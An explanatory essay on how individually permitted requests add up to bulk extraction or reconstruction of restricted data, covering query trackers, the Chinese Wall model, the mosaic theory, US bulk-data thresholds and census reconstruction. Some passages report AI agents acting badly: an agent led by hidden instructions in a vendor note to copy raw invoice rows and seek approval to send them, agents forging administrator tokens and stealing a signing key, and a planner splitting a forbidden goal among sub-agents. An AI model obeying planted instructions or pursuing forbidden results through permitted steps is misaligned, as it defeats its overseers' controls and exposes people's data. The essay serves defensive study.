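# How individually permitted actions add up to bulk extraction or reconstruction of restricted data

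## How can a series of permitted requests produce a forbidden result?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which data. Most access control systems check each request separately against a set of rules, then allow or refuse it. These checks can miss harms that arise only when requests are combined. A clerk can copy a whole customer file one customer at a time, and an analyst can work out a colleague's salary from two payroll totals that the system allows the analyst to see. Database researchers call leaks like the analyst's the inference problem. Census agencies had worked on it for decades when *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) surveyed the remedies. The subject is getting attention again because AI systems now write database queries and combine the results, often without anyone inspecting each step.

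### Rules that look at one request

Several definitions in the *access control* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describe a process of "granting or denying specific requests". The most common forms of access control usually do this through per-request permissions, which are rules that allow or refuse one action without regard to what came before it.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs rather than to people, so anyone who holds the role of payroll clerk may open payroll records. Under the definition in NIST's *role-based access control (RBAC)*, a role can also inherit permissions from other roles. With row-level security, the database tests each row of a table against a condition and returns only the rows that pass, so a manager sees only their own accounts. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* recommends conditions that use only the current values in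 the row, since these are the simplest and fastest. Such conditions can't take into account what the same user has already read. PostgreSQL does let a condition consult other tables, so a designer could in principle build a log of past reads and have the condition check it. However, *Row Security Policies* warns that such look-ups can create timing errors that leak data.

A stateless rule depends only on the information that arrives with a request. One example in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) is a cap of 10 credits on any transfer. Because the rule checks only the amount in the current request, it blocks a transfer of 11 credits but allows ten transfers of 10. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), role-based access control has the same limitation, as does attribute-based access control, which tests properties such as a user's department or clearance. Neither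 evaluates sequences of actions.

### Twelve employees and two failures

An invented company with twelve employees is enough to show the problem. Salaries are in thousands.

| Name | Department | Sex | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abara | Engineering | F | 62 |
| Brandt | Engineering | M | 58 |
| Castillo | Engineering | M | 71 |
| Dufour | Engineering | F | 66 |
| Eriksen | Sales | M | 45 |
| Farouk | Sales | F | 49 |
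| Greco | Sales | M | 52 |
| Huang | Sales | M | 41 |
| Ivanova | Finance | F | 57 |
| Jensen | Finance | M | 63 |
| Kaur | Finance | F | 54 |
| Lindqvist | Legal | F | 83 |

Suppose a help-desk worker is allowed to open any employee's record, because any employee might call with a question about their pay. The system shows one record at a time and offers no way to export the table. The worker opens Abara's record, then Brandt's, and after twelve look-ups has the whole table. Each look-up is identical to one the worker makes on an ordinary day, and having opened Abara's record does not bar the worker from opening Brandt's.

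Now suppose an analyst may not open records and may only make statistical queries, which ask for a count, sum or average over a group of records. The system refuses any query about a group of fewer than three people, so a request for the Legal department's salary total fails because Lindqvist works there alone. The analyst instead asks for the total across all departments, which is 701, and then for the total across all departments except Legal, which is 618. These groups have twelve and eleven members, far above the minimum.

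701 − 618 = 83

That is Lindqvist's salary. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows the same trick on a twelve-person table for an imaginary university, where 194 minus 179 gives the salary, in thousands of dollars, of the only female professor of computer science. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it with tax totals, subtracting a total that leaves out a region with a single taxpayer from the total for all regions. Denning and colleagues showed that the obvious repair, refusing very large groups as well as very small ones, also fails, using specially built queries that they called trackers.

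The analyst also had to know that Legal has one member and that the member is Lindqvist, which the two totals do not show. Two counts give the number of members (12 − 11 = 1), but the name has to come from elsewhere, perhaps a staff directory or a conversation. Safe thresholds are so hard to set because of this outside knowledge, which the person asking already has and can combine with the answers. If the company lowered its minimum group to two, Ivanova could ask for the salary total of the women in Finance, get 111, subtract her own 57 and know that Kaur earns 54. Denning and Schlorer gave this as a reason to treat even groups of two as sensitive.

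Outside knowledge can also be as simple as an organisation's format for email addresses. In tests for *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a filter kept protected email addresses away from AI agents, but in four of 1,065 trials the agent's final answer contained the exact address. The agents had seen the person's name and combined it with the address format, which they already knew. Such cases were rare, but the filter worked as designed in all four, and no improvement to it would have prevented them.

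*Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a 1990s US government report by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, lists common knowledge, common sense and expertise in the field among the things people use to infer information they aren't allowed to read. Many researchers instead assume that the adversary knows only what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues thought this assumption was unrealistic, which seems right.

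### Three different outcomes

The help-desk case is an example of bulk extraction, which means copying most or all of a collection through requests that are each allowed. The company wants its staff to open a record when a task requires it, but it doesn't want anyone to copy most of the file. Its software checks only whether a worker may see the record requested, while the amount copied builds up over many requests. Three look-ups in a morning are routine and twelve in a minute are not, but no single look-up marks the point where routine use ended.

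The analyst's subtraction is reconstruction, which means working out restricted records from answers that do not state them. The company wants nobody outside payroll to learn an individual's salary, but neither 701 nor 618 is an individual's salary, so a filter that scanned every answer for protected values would find none. In the help-desk case, however, every stolen value appeared on the screen. Denning and colleagues called any deduction like the analyst's a compromise, including negative ones, where the questioner learns only that a person does not earn a certain amount.

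A compilation is a collection that is more sensitive than any item in it, regardless of how someone obtains it. The traditional example, which Ashby and colleagues repeat, is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Presumably the agency wants to hide its size, its structure, or the names of certain specialists. Ashby and colleagues complain that the policy doesn't make clear which, and that nobody can design a sensible control until someone decides. A caller who asks for one number learns none of these. The staff table is a less sensitive example. Each employee's name and department may be on a business card, but a competitor could learn from the full list that the company relies on four engineers and one lawyer. Legal systems and classification rules differ on when such a list deserves protection of its own.

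People can obtain a compilation through bulk extraction or by combining small amounts of data from several sources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a personal assistant program with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts. The program may infer relationships that no single source disclosed, without copying any of the four sources in bulk.

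### Why the sequence matters

The subtraction works because a set of answers can imply a fact that no single answer implies. Many possible staff tables fit the answer 701, and Lindqvist's salary varies among them. The answer 618 covers eleven other people and, on its own, gives no information about her. But Lindqvist earns 83 in every table that fits both answers.

A stateless rule judges each request on its own, so it must treat the query for the total without Legal the same way whether or not the analyst already has the full total. The company can only refuse that query to everyone or allow it to everyone. Refusing it would frustrate a finance manager who has good reasons to exclude legal costs, and it would hardly slow the analyst down. If the system accepts any group of three or more, 1,981 groups leave Lindqvist out, and each reveals her salary once the analyst also has the total for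 the same group with her added. To allow either total alone but block the pair, the system has to keep a record of the queries it has already answered.

The point also applies outside arithmetic. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a new form of a classical result about security properties, that parts which each satisfy a policy may violate it when combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) separates local violations, which are visible in the request itself, from cumulative ones, which are visible only when the request is considered with earlier steps. In its example, a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file, and the agent then asks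 for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks acceptable on its own because the recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name looks ordinary.

People who judge one request at a time are bad at spotting a forbidden result that builds up across several. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 39 of 120. The log can't explain the whole difference, because the fuller screen added other information too, and about a third of the unsafe requests were local violations that could be recognized without any history. Still, 39 is a lot, and a reviewer can have the whole history on the screen and fail to connect its parts.

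### Sessions, document collections and data agents

Any system that keeps a record of earlier requests needs a rule for grouping them. A session is a continuous series of requests that the system groups together, such as everything between logging in and logging out. The system sets this boundary, so an analyst who asks for one total on Monday and the other on Tuesday may have used two sessions, but subtracting one total from the other still gives the same result.

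Two kinds of AI system have extended the problem beyond statistical databases. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection, typically a private one. Each answer to an ordinary question may reveal a little of the underlying text. A data agent is an AI system that plans and runs database queries and analysis code to answer a request. If asked to find anomalies in last quarter's sales by region, the agent chooses which tables to read and in what order.

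In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) define compositional leakage as a disclosure that emerges only when someone combines two or more responses that are each within policy. They regard it as the risk most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses of this type in at least three of the six data agents they tested.

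It is less clear how far the older database theory applies to agents. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the principle carries over but the remedies do not transfer directly, because the theory assumes a fixed dataset and numerical queries, while an agent combines changing sources of many types by reasoning in ordinary language. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) asks whether a user who is permitted to access items d₁ to dⱼ may also have r, the result of combining them with a function f. When f is subtraction, as in the staff table, anyone can check what it reveals, but in an agent f is a neural network, and nobody has a formal description of what it will produce.

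### Stolen keys and over-broad permissions

Ashby and colleagues stress that leaks by inference do not come from breaking a security mechanism. The main threat is an insider with authorised access to part of the data. Credential theft, by contrast, does break rules. In one incident described in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), AI agents used a software flaw to turn a forged administrator token into a valid one, and later stole the key that signs such tokens. Patches and better-guarded keys are the right response to those steps. The paper also considers a planning agent that splits a forbidden goal into permitted actions and divides them among its sub-agents. Because each action is permitted, a checker that keeps no record admits them all, and there is no flaw to patch.

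An over-broad permission can expose restricted data in a single request, so it is a different problem from a series of permitted requests that add up to a forbidden result, though the two are easy to confuse. Many data agents connect to the database through one shared account that can read far more than most users may. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a guide to the tax tables with sample rows, and the agent opens personal taxpayer records that the user's own account could not reach. Giving the agent an account with narrower permissions would prevent this.

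The help desk worker needs permission to open any record, even if a critic could consider that too broad as well, because the worker can't know in advance who will call. If the permission covered only six employees, the other six would get no help. The job never requires opening all the records, but a per-request rule can't express the difference between access to any record and access to all of them. Real attacks can exploit both weaknesses at once, as the reconstruction attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests did, so narrowing permissions is still worth doing because it leaves less to copy or deduce. But it doesn't prevent the subtraction when the analyst's job requires both totals.

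## When is a collection more sensitive than its parts?

Before software can stop the help-desk worker from copying the company's staff table, a person has to decide how many records are too many, or which facts no one person should have together. Intelligence agencies, financial firms, courts and regulators have all faced the same choice. Some of their rules depend on how much a person has gathered (volume), some on what the pieces reveal together (combination), and some on what the person wants them for (purpose).

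### Secret documents with unclassified parts

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs the classification of US national security information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that merits classification and that the individual items do not reveal. NASA's *Compilation* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats both conditions and defines a compilation as "an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items of information".

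A collection is more sensitive than its parts when combining them reveals something new, regardless of the collection's size. Suppose one unclassified memo gives the date a certain ship leaves port, and another gives the date a certain weapon leaves the same port by sea. Together, the memos show which ship carries the weapon, so an official could classify the pair. A million pages of tide tables would stay unclassified if combining them revealed nothing new.

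The intelligence agency's telephone book is a harder case, because the official has to name the relationship that the whole book reveals. Federal marking rules also require a note with the document explaining when its parts amount to a classified compilation and when they don't. This partly answers the complaint by Ashby and colleagues that nobody could tell what the agency wanted to hide, but the rules still depend on officials noticing the problem. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, under an earlier order with the same wording, the Chief of Naval Operations had to tell Navy classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

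*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that first appeared as an article for classification managers in 1992, opens by granting that it might seem obvious that a collection of unclassified items should not be classified. Some specialists would instead classify whichever items give the secret away. That works well for the ship, where hiding the weapon's departure date is enough. It fails for the telephone book, where no entry matters more than any other. It also fails for Lindqvist's salary, because the company would have to restrict at least one total in every pair that reveals it.

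### The aggregation problem in military databases

The executive order governs people who assemble documents. It helps much less against someone who reads the items one at a time, a problem the designers of military databases had to deal with.

A multilevel database holds records at several classification levels and shows each user only the records their clearance covers. The standard design, the Bell-LaPadula model, compares the user's clearance with the item's label, and neither depends on what the user has already read. If an agency labels each entry in its phone book unclassified, a clerk with no clearance can copy the whole book entry by entry, but if it labels each entry secret, the clerk can't look up any number. Database researchers called this the aggregation problem.

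When the secret is a link between two facts, a decent fix is to store the facts in separate open tables and keep the link in a restricted one. The company with twelve employees could show everyone a list of names and a list of salaries in a different order, and let only payroll see which salary belongs to whom. Outside knowledge weakens this protection, since a reader who knows that the lawyer earns the most can identify 83 as the lawyer's salary.

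When entries are secret only in quantity, the agency can't protect them by restricting a link between them. If it decides that ten entries are harmless and eleven are secret, the eleventh entry looks just like the first, so its label would have to depend on how many entries the reader already has.

### The Chinese Wall model

David Brewer and Michael Nash built a formal model with that kind of dependence in 1989. They had UK financial firms in mind, where legally binding stock exchange rules barred advisers from taking one client's secrets to its competitor. Their Chinese Wall model sorts files into company datasets and groups the datasets of competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A consultant may read the files of at most one company in each class.

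Sandhu, in *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, uses two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y. A new consultant has read nothing and may open any file. Suppose the consultant opens one on Bank A. The rest of Bank A's files stay open, as do those of both oil companies, but Bank B's files are now closed. If the consultant next opens a file on X, Y's files close as well. In symbols, the consultant may read a file f only if, for every file p that the consultant has already read,

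company(f) = company(p) or class(f) ≠ class(p)

Young's *The Chinese Wall Policy* gives the example of a product-liability lawyer who advises American Airlines. The lawyer could not also advise United, but could take McDonald's as a client.

Two consultants with the same job and the same clearance can therefore get different answers to the same request. The firm also needs at least four consultants to cover four competing banks.

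Consultants can also leak confidential data through the files they write. Suppose one consultant works for Bank A and oil company X, and a colleague works for Bank B and X. If the first consultant copies Bank A's plans into X's file, the colleague can read them without opening anything that belongs to Bank A. Brewer and Nash therefore barred consultants from writing to one company's files if they could read confidential data about another. This rule proved too restrictive. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, found that it let a consultant get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life, and proposed conflict classes that change over time instead. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, argued that the rule was too strict because the model treated a person and the programs running on that person's behalf as the same thing.

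A wall of this kind suits cases where someone can list the conflicts in advance, as banks can with their competitors. Listing them is harder for the staff table, where thousands of pairs of totals differ by one person and longer chains of queries can also isolate a salary. The model also sets no limit on volume, so a consultant who has chosen Bank A may copy every file on it.

### The mosaic theory in US courts

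American judges faced the same problem in cases about government secrecy. From the 1970s, government lawyers argued that a detail that looks harmless to a judge may be the missing piece for a foreign intelligence service, an argument that became known as the mosaic theory. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985) and let the agency withhold the names of researchers who had worked on MKULTRA, its mind-control programme. The theory has no obvious limit, because almost any fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with others.

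Defendants later used the theory against the government. Under the Fourth Amendment, police generally need a warrant for a search, but watching a car on a public road doesn't count as one. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that tracking a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks did count, because the pattern reveals habits that no single trip shows. The Supreme Court decided the same case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed on the car, but five justices accepted in separate opinions that long-term tracking invades privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records from a phone company is a search. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also one.

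Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, objected in a 2012 article that nobody can say when separate actions become a mosaic. Courts had until then judged each police action separately, much as a system with a per-request rule checks each request. Once they add actions together, they have to decide how long is too long, which kinds of surveillance count towards the same total, and what happens to evidence that police gathered along the way. Kerr thought courts should keep judging each action separately. He illustrated the problem with a Massachusetts case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment* (2020). For two and a half months, licence-plate readers had alerted police each time a suspected heroin dealer's car crossed either of the two bridges to Cape Cod. The state's highest court endorsed the mosaic theory but ruled that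 cameras on two bridges revealed too little to make a mosaic, which gives little guidance to police with cameras on ten.

Justice Samuel Alito had already replied in *Jones* that a court need not fix the exact point when a case lies well past it, and that officers in doubt can ask for a warrant. That is a fair answer for people who can ask a judge, but a database must answer or refuse each request immediately, unless its owner has it send doubtful ones to a supervisor. The other obvious reply is to choose a number and defend it as a convention, which is roughly how Alito later treated the seven days in *Carpenter*.

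In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court majority rejected any minimum duration for location tracking to count as a search. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had obtained Google location data for phones near the scene, including two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The government considered two hours too little to be a search. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned for the majority that even one trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that a two-hour limit restrains police very little if they can pick the two hours from a complete record.

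Kagan's opinion also treats the difficulty of drawing a line as a reason to protect the data from the first minute, whereas Kerr, who had filed an amicus brief (2026) on the government's side, took it as a reason to keep judging each step alone. If the limit were six hours, Kagan asks in a footnote, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would federal and state investigators of the same crime get six hours each? Anyone who decides where a database session ends, or which users to count together, faces the same questions.

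Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. That looks premature. The Court could drop the threshold because it was willing to protect even a small amount of phone data. But anyone may look at a licence plate on a public road, so judges who want to limit plate-reader databases still have to consider how much data is involved. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma held in *United States v. Kyle* that a deputy had conducted a Fourth Amendment search by retrieving more than 50 sightings of a car over about a month. Nearly every earlier court had ruled the other way, and a smaller query might still be allowed, according to Mondaq's *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated The Fourth Amendment*. In January a federal judge in Virginia had accepted Norfolk's system, which keeps 21 days of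 data from about 175 camera clusters. The drivers who sued have appealed, as SoylentNews reported. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent cases as a turn against such searches.

The help desk is more like the plate readers than like Google. Guarding the first record would require a supervisor to approve every phone call, so the company has to set a threshold and accept that Kerr's objection applies.

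### Thresholds in the US bulk data rule

A 2025 US Justice Department rule restricts transfers of Americans' data to China, Russia and four other countries of concern, and to people and companies with ties to them. The rule bans some transactions, such as selling the data, and attaches security conditions to others. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) sets several thresholds for how much data counts as bulk over any 12 months.

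| Kind of data | Bulk means more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise geolocation data | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Covered personal identifiers, such as names linked to Social Security numbers | 100,000 people |

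The count covers all transactions between the same American party and the same foreign party. A broker who sells one buyer the health records of 2,000 new people each month passes the threshold in the sixth month. A mixed dataset is subject to the lowest threshold among its categories, and removing names or encrypting the data doesn't change the count.

A seller can check these figures before a sale, which nobody could do with a mosaic. They also determine when the count restarts and whose transactions are added together, though the rule for adding them leaves a gap. Two unconnected brokers could each sell health records on 9,000 people, with no overlap, to the same Chinese company. The buyer would hold records on 18,000 people, but neither seller would have reached the limit. The ban on transactions designed to evade the rule wouldn't cover these sales, because neither broker was trying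 to evade it.

The number of records in a dataset gives little indication of whose data it contains. The department therefore set no minimum number for what it calls government-related data, which includes precise location data from listed sensitive sites, so even one record can fall under the rule.

The rule's definition of personal identifiers also contains a combination test. A list of home addresses doesn't qualify on its own, but it does if the seller describes it as the addresses of active-duty military officers in Howard County, Maryland, because that description links every address to something sensitive. The list wouldn't qualify if the seller described it as the addresses of households that watched most of a popular television series.

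### Purpose limitation and contextual integrity

European privacy law relies more on purpose. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule is called purpose limitation. To judge whether a new use is compatible, an organisation considers how closely the purposes are related, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. The rule is less strict for research and statistics, provided that suitable safeguards are in place.

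Purpose limitation doesn't depend on a threshold for the number of records. A help-desk worker who opens one salary record out of curiosity violates it, while a payroll clerk who opens all twelve on payday does not. A companion principle, data minimisation, limits the amount of data to what the purpose requires. That seems the right way to treat volume, since the twelve records needed for a payroll run would be far too many for one phone call.

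Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed a broader theory in the 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. Nissenbaum describes a flow by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared (the "transmission principle"). If a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed.

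The theory gives a different explanation of what is wrong with compiling public records. A court file and a property register are each open for reasons specific to their own setting, and a broker who merges them moves their contents into a setting with different norms. Similarly, a help desk worker may see an employee's salary because that employee has called. A worker who sets out to copy the whole table breaks this norm on opening Abara's record, long before a counter would detect anything unusual.

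Nissenbaum accepts that a flow of information can break an established norm and still be justified if it serves the aims of the setting better than the old practice did. This allows customs to change, but people can disagree about the aims, and a program can't settle those disagreements. A more basic problem with purpose limitation is that people can lie about why they want the data. Enforcing a declared purpose is also a technical problem of its own.

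### A case that each test gets wrong

The staff table shows where the tests fail. Suppose the volume limit is five records a day, the combination test is the one in the executive order, and the company somehow knows everyone's true purpose.

| Case | Right answer | Volume | Combination | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk worker copies all twelve records | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
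| Payroll clerk opens all twelve on payday | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Curious analyst subtracts two totals | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approved cost report prints both totals | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The volume limit stops the payroll clerk, who needs every record, but not the analyst, who never needs to open one. Setting a different limit would not help.

The combination test does not catch the copying of the full salary table. Each record already states a name and a salary, so the table adds no relationship of the kind the executive order describes. The table does show who earns more than whom, but so do any two records, and a test that treated that comparison as secret would keep the help desk from handling more than one call.

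The cost report is the hard case for judging requests by their purpose. Managers have asked what the company spends on salaries with and without its legal department, and an analyst prints 701 and 618 on the same page. The request is genuine, and the analyst has no interest in Lindqvist and uses the data only for the report. But every manager who reads it can subtract one figure from the other and learn what Lindqvist earns.

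Companies set volume limits because a program can count the records someone opens but can't observe why they opened them. If the company knew everyone's purpose, it could handle all four cases with the purpose and combination tests and drop the volume limit.

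## How do answers about groups reveal individual records?

The company with twelve employees refuses questions about very small groups, but its analyst got round the rule by subtracting one large total from another. Denning and colleagues analysed a stricter rule that also refuses questions about very large groups. With a minimum of k, the system answers only when at least k people are in the group and at least k are outside it.

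### Trackers

With the company's minimum of three, the stricter system answers questions only about groups of three to nine people, so it refuses both totals the analyst used before. It still gives the total for all six women, 371, and for the five women outside Legal, 288, and the difference is again Lindqvist's 83.

Building on earlier work by Schlorer, Denning and colleagues called a group like the women outside Legal an individual tracker. The questioner takes a description that fits only one person ("a woman in Legal") and splits it into two parts. One question covers everyone who fits the first part (all women), and the other covers only those among them who don't fit the second (women outside Legal). Each new target needs a new tracker, and the questioner has to know enough about the target to build it.

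A general tracker is any group that includes at least 2k people and leaves out at least 2k. It works against the whole database and requires no knowledge of anyone in it. In the staff table, the group must have exactly six members, and the company employs six men. The analyst adds the men's total of 330 to the women's total of 371 and gets the whole payroll, 701, which the system had refused to give. The analyst then asks for the total for everyone who is a man or works in Legal (413) and the total for everyone who is a woman or works in Legal (371).

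413 + 371 − 701 = 83

Anyone in Legal belongs to both of these groups and everyone else belongs to exactly one, so subtracting the payroll leaves only Legal. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the lawyer is a man or a woman. For any group C that is too small to ask about and any general tracker T,

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − [total(T) + total(not T)]

The system will answer every question on the right-hand side. T has at most n − 2k members, so adding fewer than k people keeps it below the upper limit of n − k.

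The company could raise the minimum group size, k. General trackers no longer exist once k exceeds a quarter of the database, but Denning and colleagues found a method using a pair of trackers that can work up to a third, and individual trackers often work beyond that. At k = 5, the system answers only queries about groups of five, six or seven people. No department has more than four employees, so the finance manager can no longer find out what any department costs. But the analyst can still get the salary totals for all the women and for the women outside Legal, and subtract one from the other to find Lindqvist's salary.

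Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever k is at most a quarter of n and the people fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes, as they usually do in a detailed database. In a medical database that Schlorer examined, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries. Denning and colleagues concluded that no database can offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics for arbitrary groups. They suggested, among other remedies, adding random errors to the data or the answers, which raises the question of how large the errors have to be.

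### Reconstruction from inexact answers

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, studied a database with one secret column of n yes/no values, such as whether each employee belongs to a union. The questioner may pick any group of people and ask how many have a yes. The system may alter each answer by at most E.

Suppose the questioner gets an answer for every possible group, then looks for any column of yes/no values that fits all the answers to within E. The search always finds one, because the true column fits. Dinur and Nissim proved that any column that fits differs from the true one in at most 4E places.

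If E is 1 and the union members among the twelve employees are Abara, Dufour, Farouk, Kaur and Lindqvist, the questioner checks each of the 4,096 possible columns, or candidates, against the answers. One candidate wrongly marks Abara, Dufour and Farouk as non-members. The true count for those three is 3, so the system must have answered at least 2. The candidate's count is 0, which differs from that answer by more than 1, so the questioner discards it. The same happens to any candidate that misses three members. It also happens to any candidate that wrongly adds three non-members, because the true count for them is 0, the answer is at most 1 and the candidate's count is 3. A surviving candidate therefore misses at most two members and adds at most two, for no more than four mistakes.

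The general proof uses the same argument. Let M be the set of people whom the candidate wrongly marks as no. The true count for M is |M| and the candidate's count is 0. Both must lie within E of the same answer, so they lie within 2E of each other, and |M| ≤ 2E. Let W be the set of people whom the candidate wrongly marks as yes. The true count for W is 0 and the candidate's count is |W|, so |W| ≤ 2E as well. The candidate therefore makes |M| + |W| mistakes in total, which is at most 4E.

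For twelve people this guarantee is weak. It ensures only eight correct values, and marking everyone as a non-member would get seven. But the maximum number of mistakes depends only on E, not on n, so with 1,000 people and the same error of 1, any candidate that fits is right about at least 996.

This attack is impractical because a thousand people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, far too many to ask about. Dinur and Nissim gave an efficient version that works if the error is well below the square root of n. The questioner asks about roughly n(log n)² random groups, each formed by including every person with probability one half. A linear program, a standard method for solving large sets of inequalities, then finds a number between 0 and 1 for each person so that every group's sum lies within E of its answer. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives the reconstruction. With high probability, it is right about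 all but a small share of people, and that share shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The square root comes from the way random groups vary. Consider 10,000 people and a candidate that is wrong about 2,500 of them, half in each direction. In a random group the mistakes partly cancel, and the candidate's count typically misses the true one by about 25. If the system's error is at most 5, any miss larger than 10 rules out the candidate, and about two random groups in three produce one. Errors of at least 100, the square root of 10,000, would hide these misses. With logarithms to base 2, n(log n)² is about 1.8 million questions here, which is a lot for a person to type but manageable for a program. The theorem describes growth rates, so this figure is only a rough guide.

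### The fundamental law of information recovery

In their textbook, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth condensed these results into what they call the fundamental law of information recovery. As *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes it, "overly accurate answers to too many questions" will inevitably destroy privacy. The more questions a data owner answers, the less accurate the answers have to be to protect privacy.

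The law sets no number of questions below which a person is safe, and two exact totals were enough to expose Lindqvist. It also doesn't imply that a handful of answers will reveal a whole database. Ten exact counts about 1,000 people have at most 1,001¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 2¹⁰⁰, while a column of 1,000 yes/no values has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. On average, at least 2⁹⁰⁰ columns fit any set of ten answers, so nobody could rebuild the column from the answers alone. The answers might still reveal one person's value, depending on which groups the questioner chose and what the questioner already knew.

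The theorems also assume a freedom that real systems often don't allow. Dinur and Nissim let the questioner pick any set of people, but most databases define groups by properties such as age or department, and a statistical agency usually publishes a fixed set of tables and takes no questions. Nobody knew whether reconstruction would still work under those conditions until someone tried it on a census.

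### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau counted 308.7 million people in 2010 and published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Before making its tables, the Bureau swapped some households with similar households elsewhere, so that an unusual family might appear in a neighbouring area. It released individual records without names only as a 10% sample and for areas with at least 100,000 people. But it published tables of counts for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which had one resident.

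The U.S. Census Bureau had assumed that counts reveal less than records. Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested this assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023; final version 2025) by reconstructing individual records from the published tables. Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist when the work began.

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, covering block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (whether a person is Hispanic). The unknowns for each block are the numbers of residents with each combination of traits, such as white, non-Hispanic men aged 67 to 69. With two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 race categories and two ethnicities, a block has 9,576 such numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each must be a whole number and can't be negative. Every published count is the sum of some of these numbers, so each count provides an equation.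 They gave the equations to commercial optimisation software, which looked for a set of records that satisfied them all.

In one Alabama census block with 16 residents, one table shows only one man aged 67 to 69. Another table, which covers only white residents, also shows one man of that age, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Together, the three tables reveal that the man is white and non-Hispanic, although no single table gives his full record. The other tables determine the remaining 15 records in the same way. A neighbour who knew the man's age could learn how the census recorded his race.

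A set of records that fits the tables may not be the true one, because another set might fit as well. Abowd and colleagues therefore ran a further optimisation to measure how much any two fitting sets could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, they could not differ at all. These tend to be small blocks, averaging about 22 people, but they held 97 million people, nearly a third of the population. In the remaining blocks, fitting sets could differ somewhat in race and ethnicity but not in sex or age group. Across the country, no more than 20.1% of the records could differ.

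Anyone can repeat this calculation with public data and find out which blocks have only one solution. An earlier run with 32 of the 34 tables had uniquely determined the records of 82.9 million people. Adding the two remaining tables, both about race, raised that number by 14.3 million, which illustrates the fundamental law.

These records come from the swapped file, which differs in places from what people told the census. When Abowd and colleagues compared the full reconstruction with the original responses, 91.9% of the records matched on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Only 46.6% matched on the exact year of age, which the block tables don't give for most adults.

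### Putting names to the records

A reconstructed record has no name. To test whether an attacker could add one, the Bureau used lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates it had bought from commercial data companies around 2010. If a person on the lists matched a reconstructed record on block, sex and age, the attacker would assume the record's race and ethnicity belonged to that person. The Bureau called this a putative re-identification. It counted the match as confirmed if the named person's original census response agreed on everything, including race and ethnicity.

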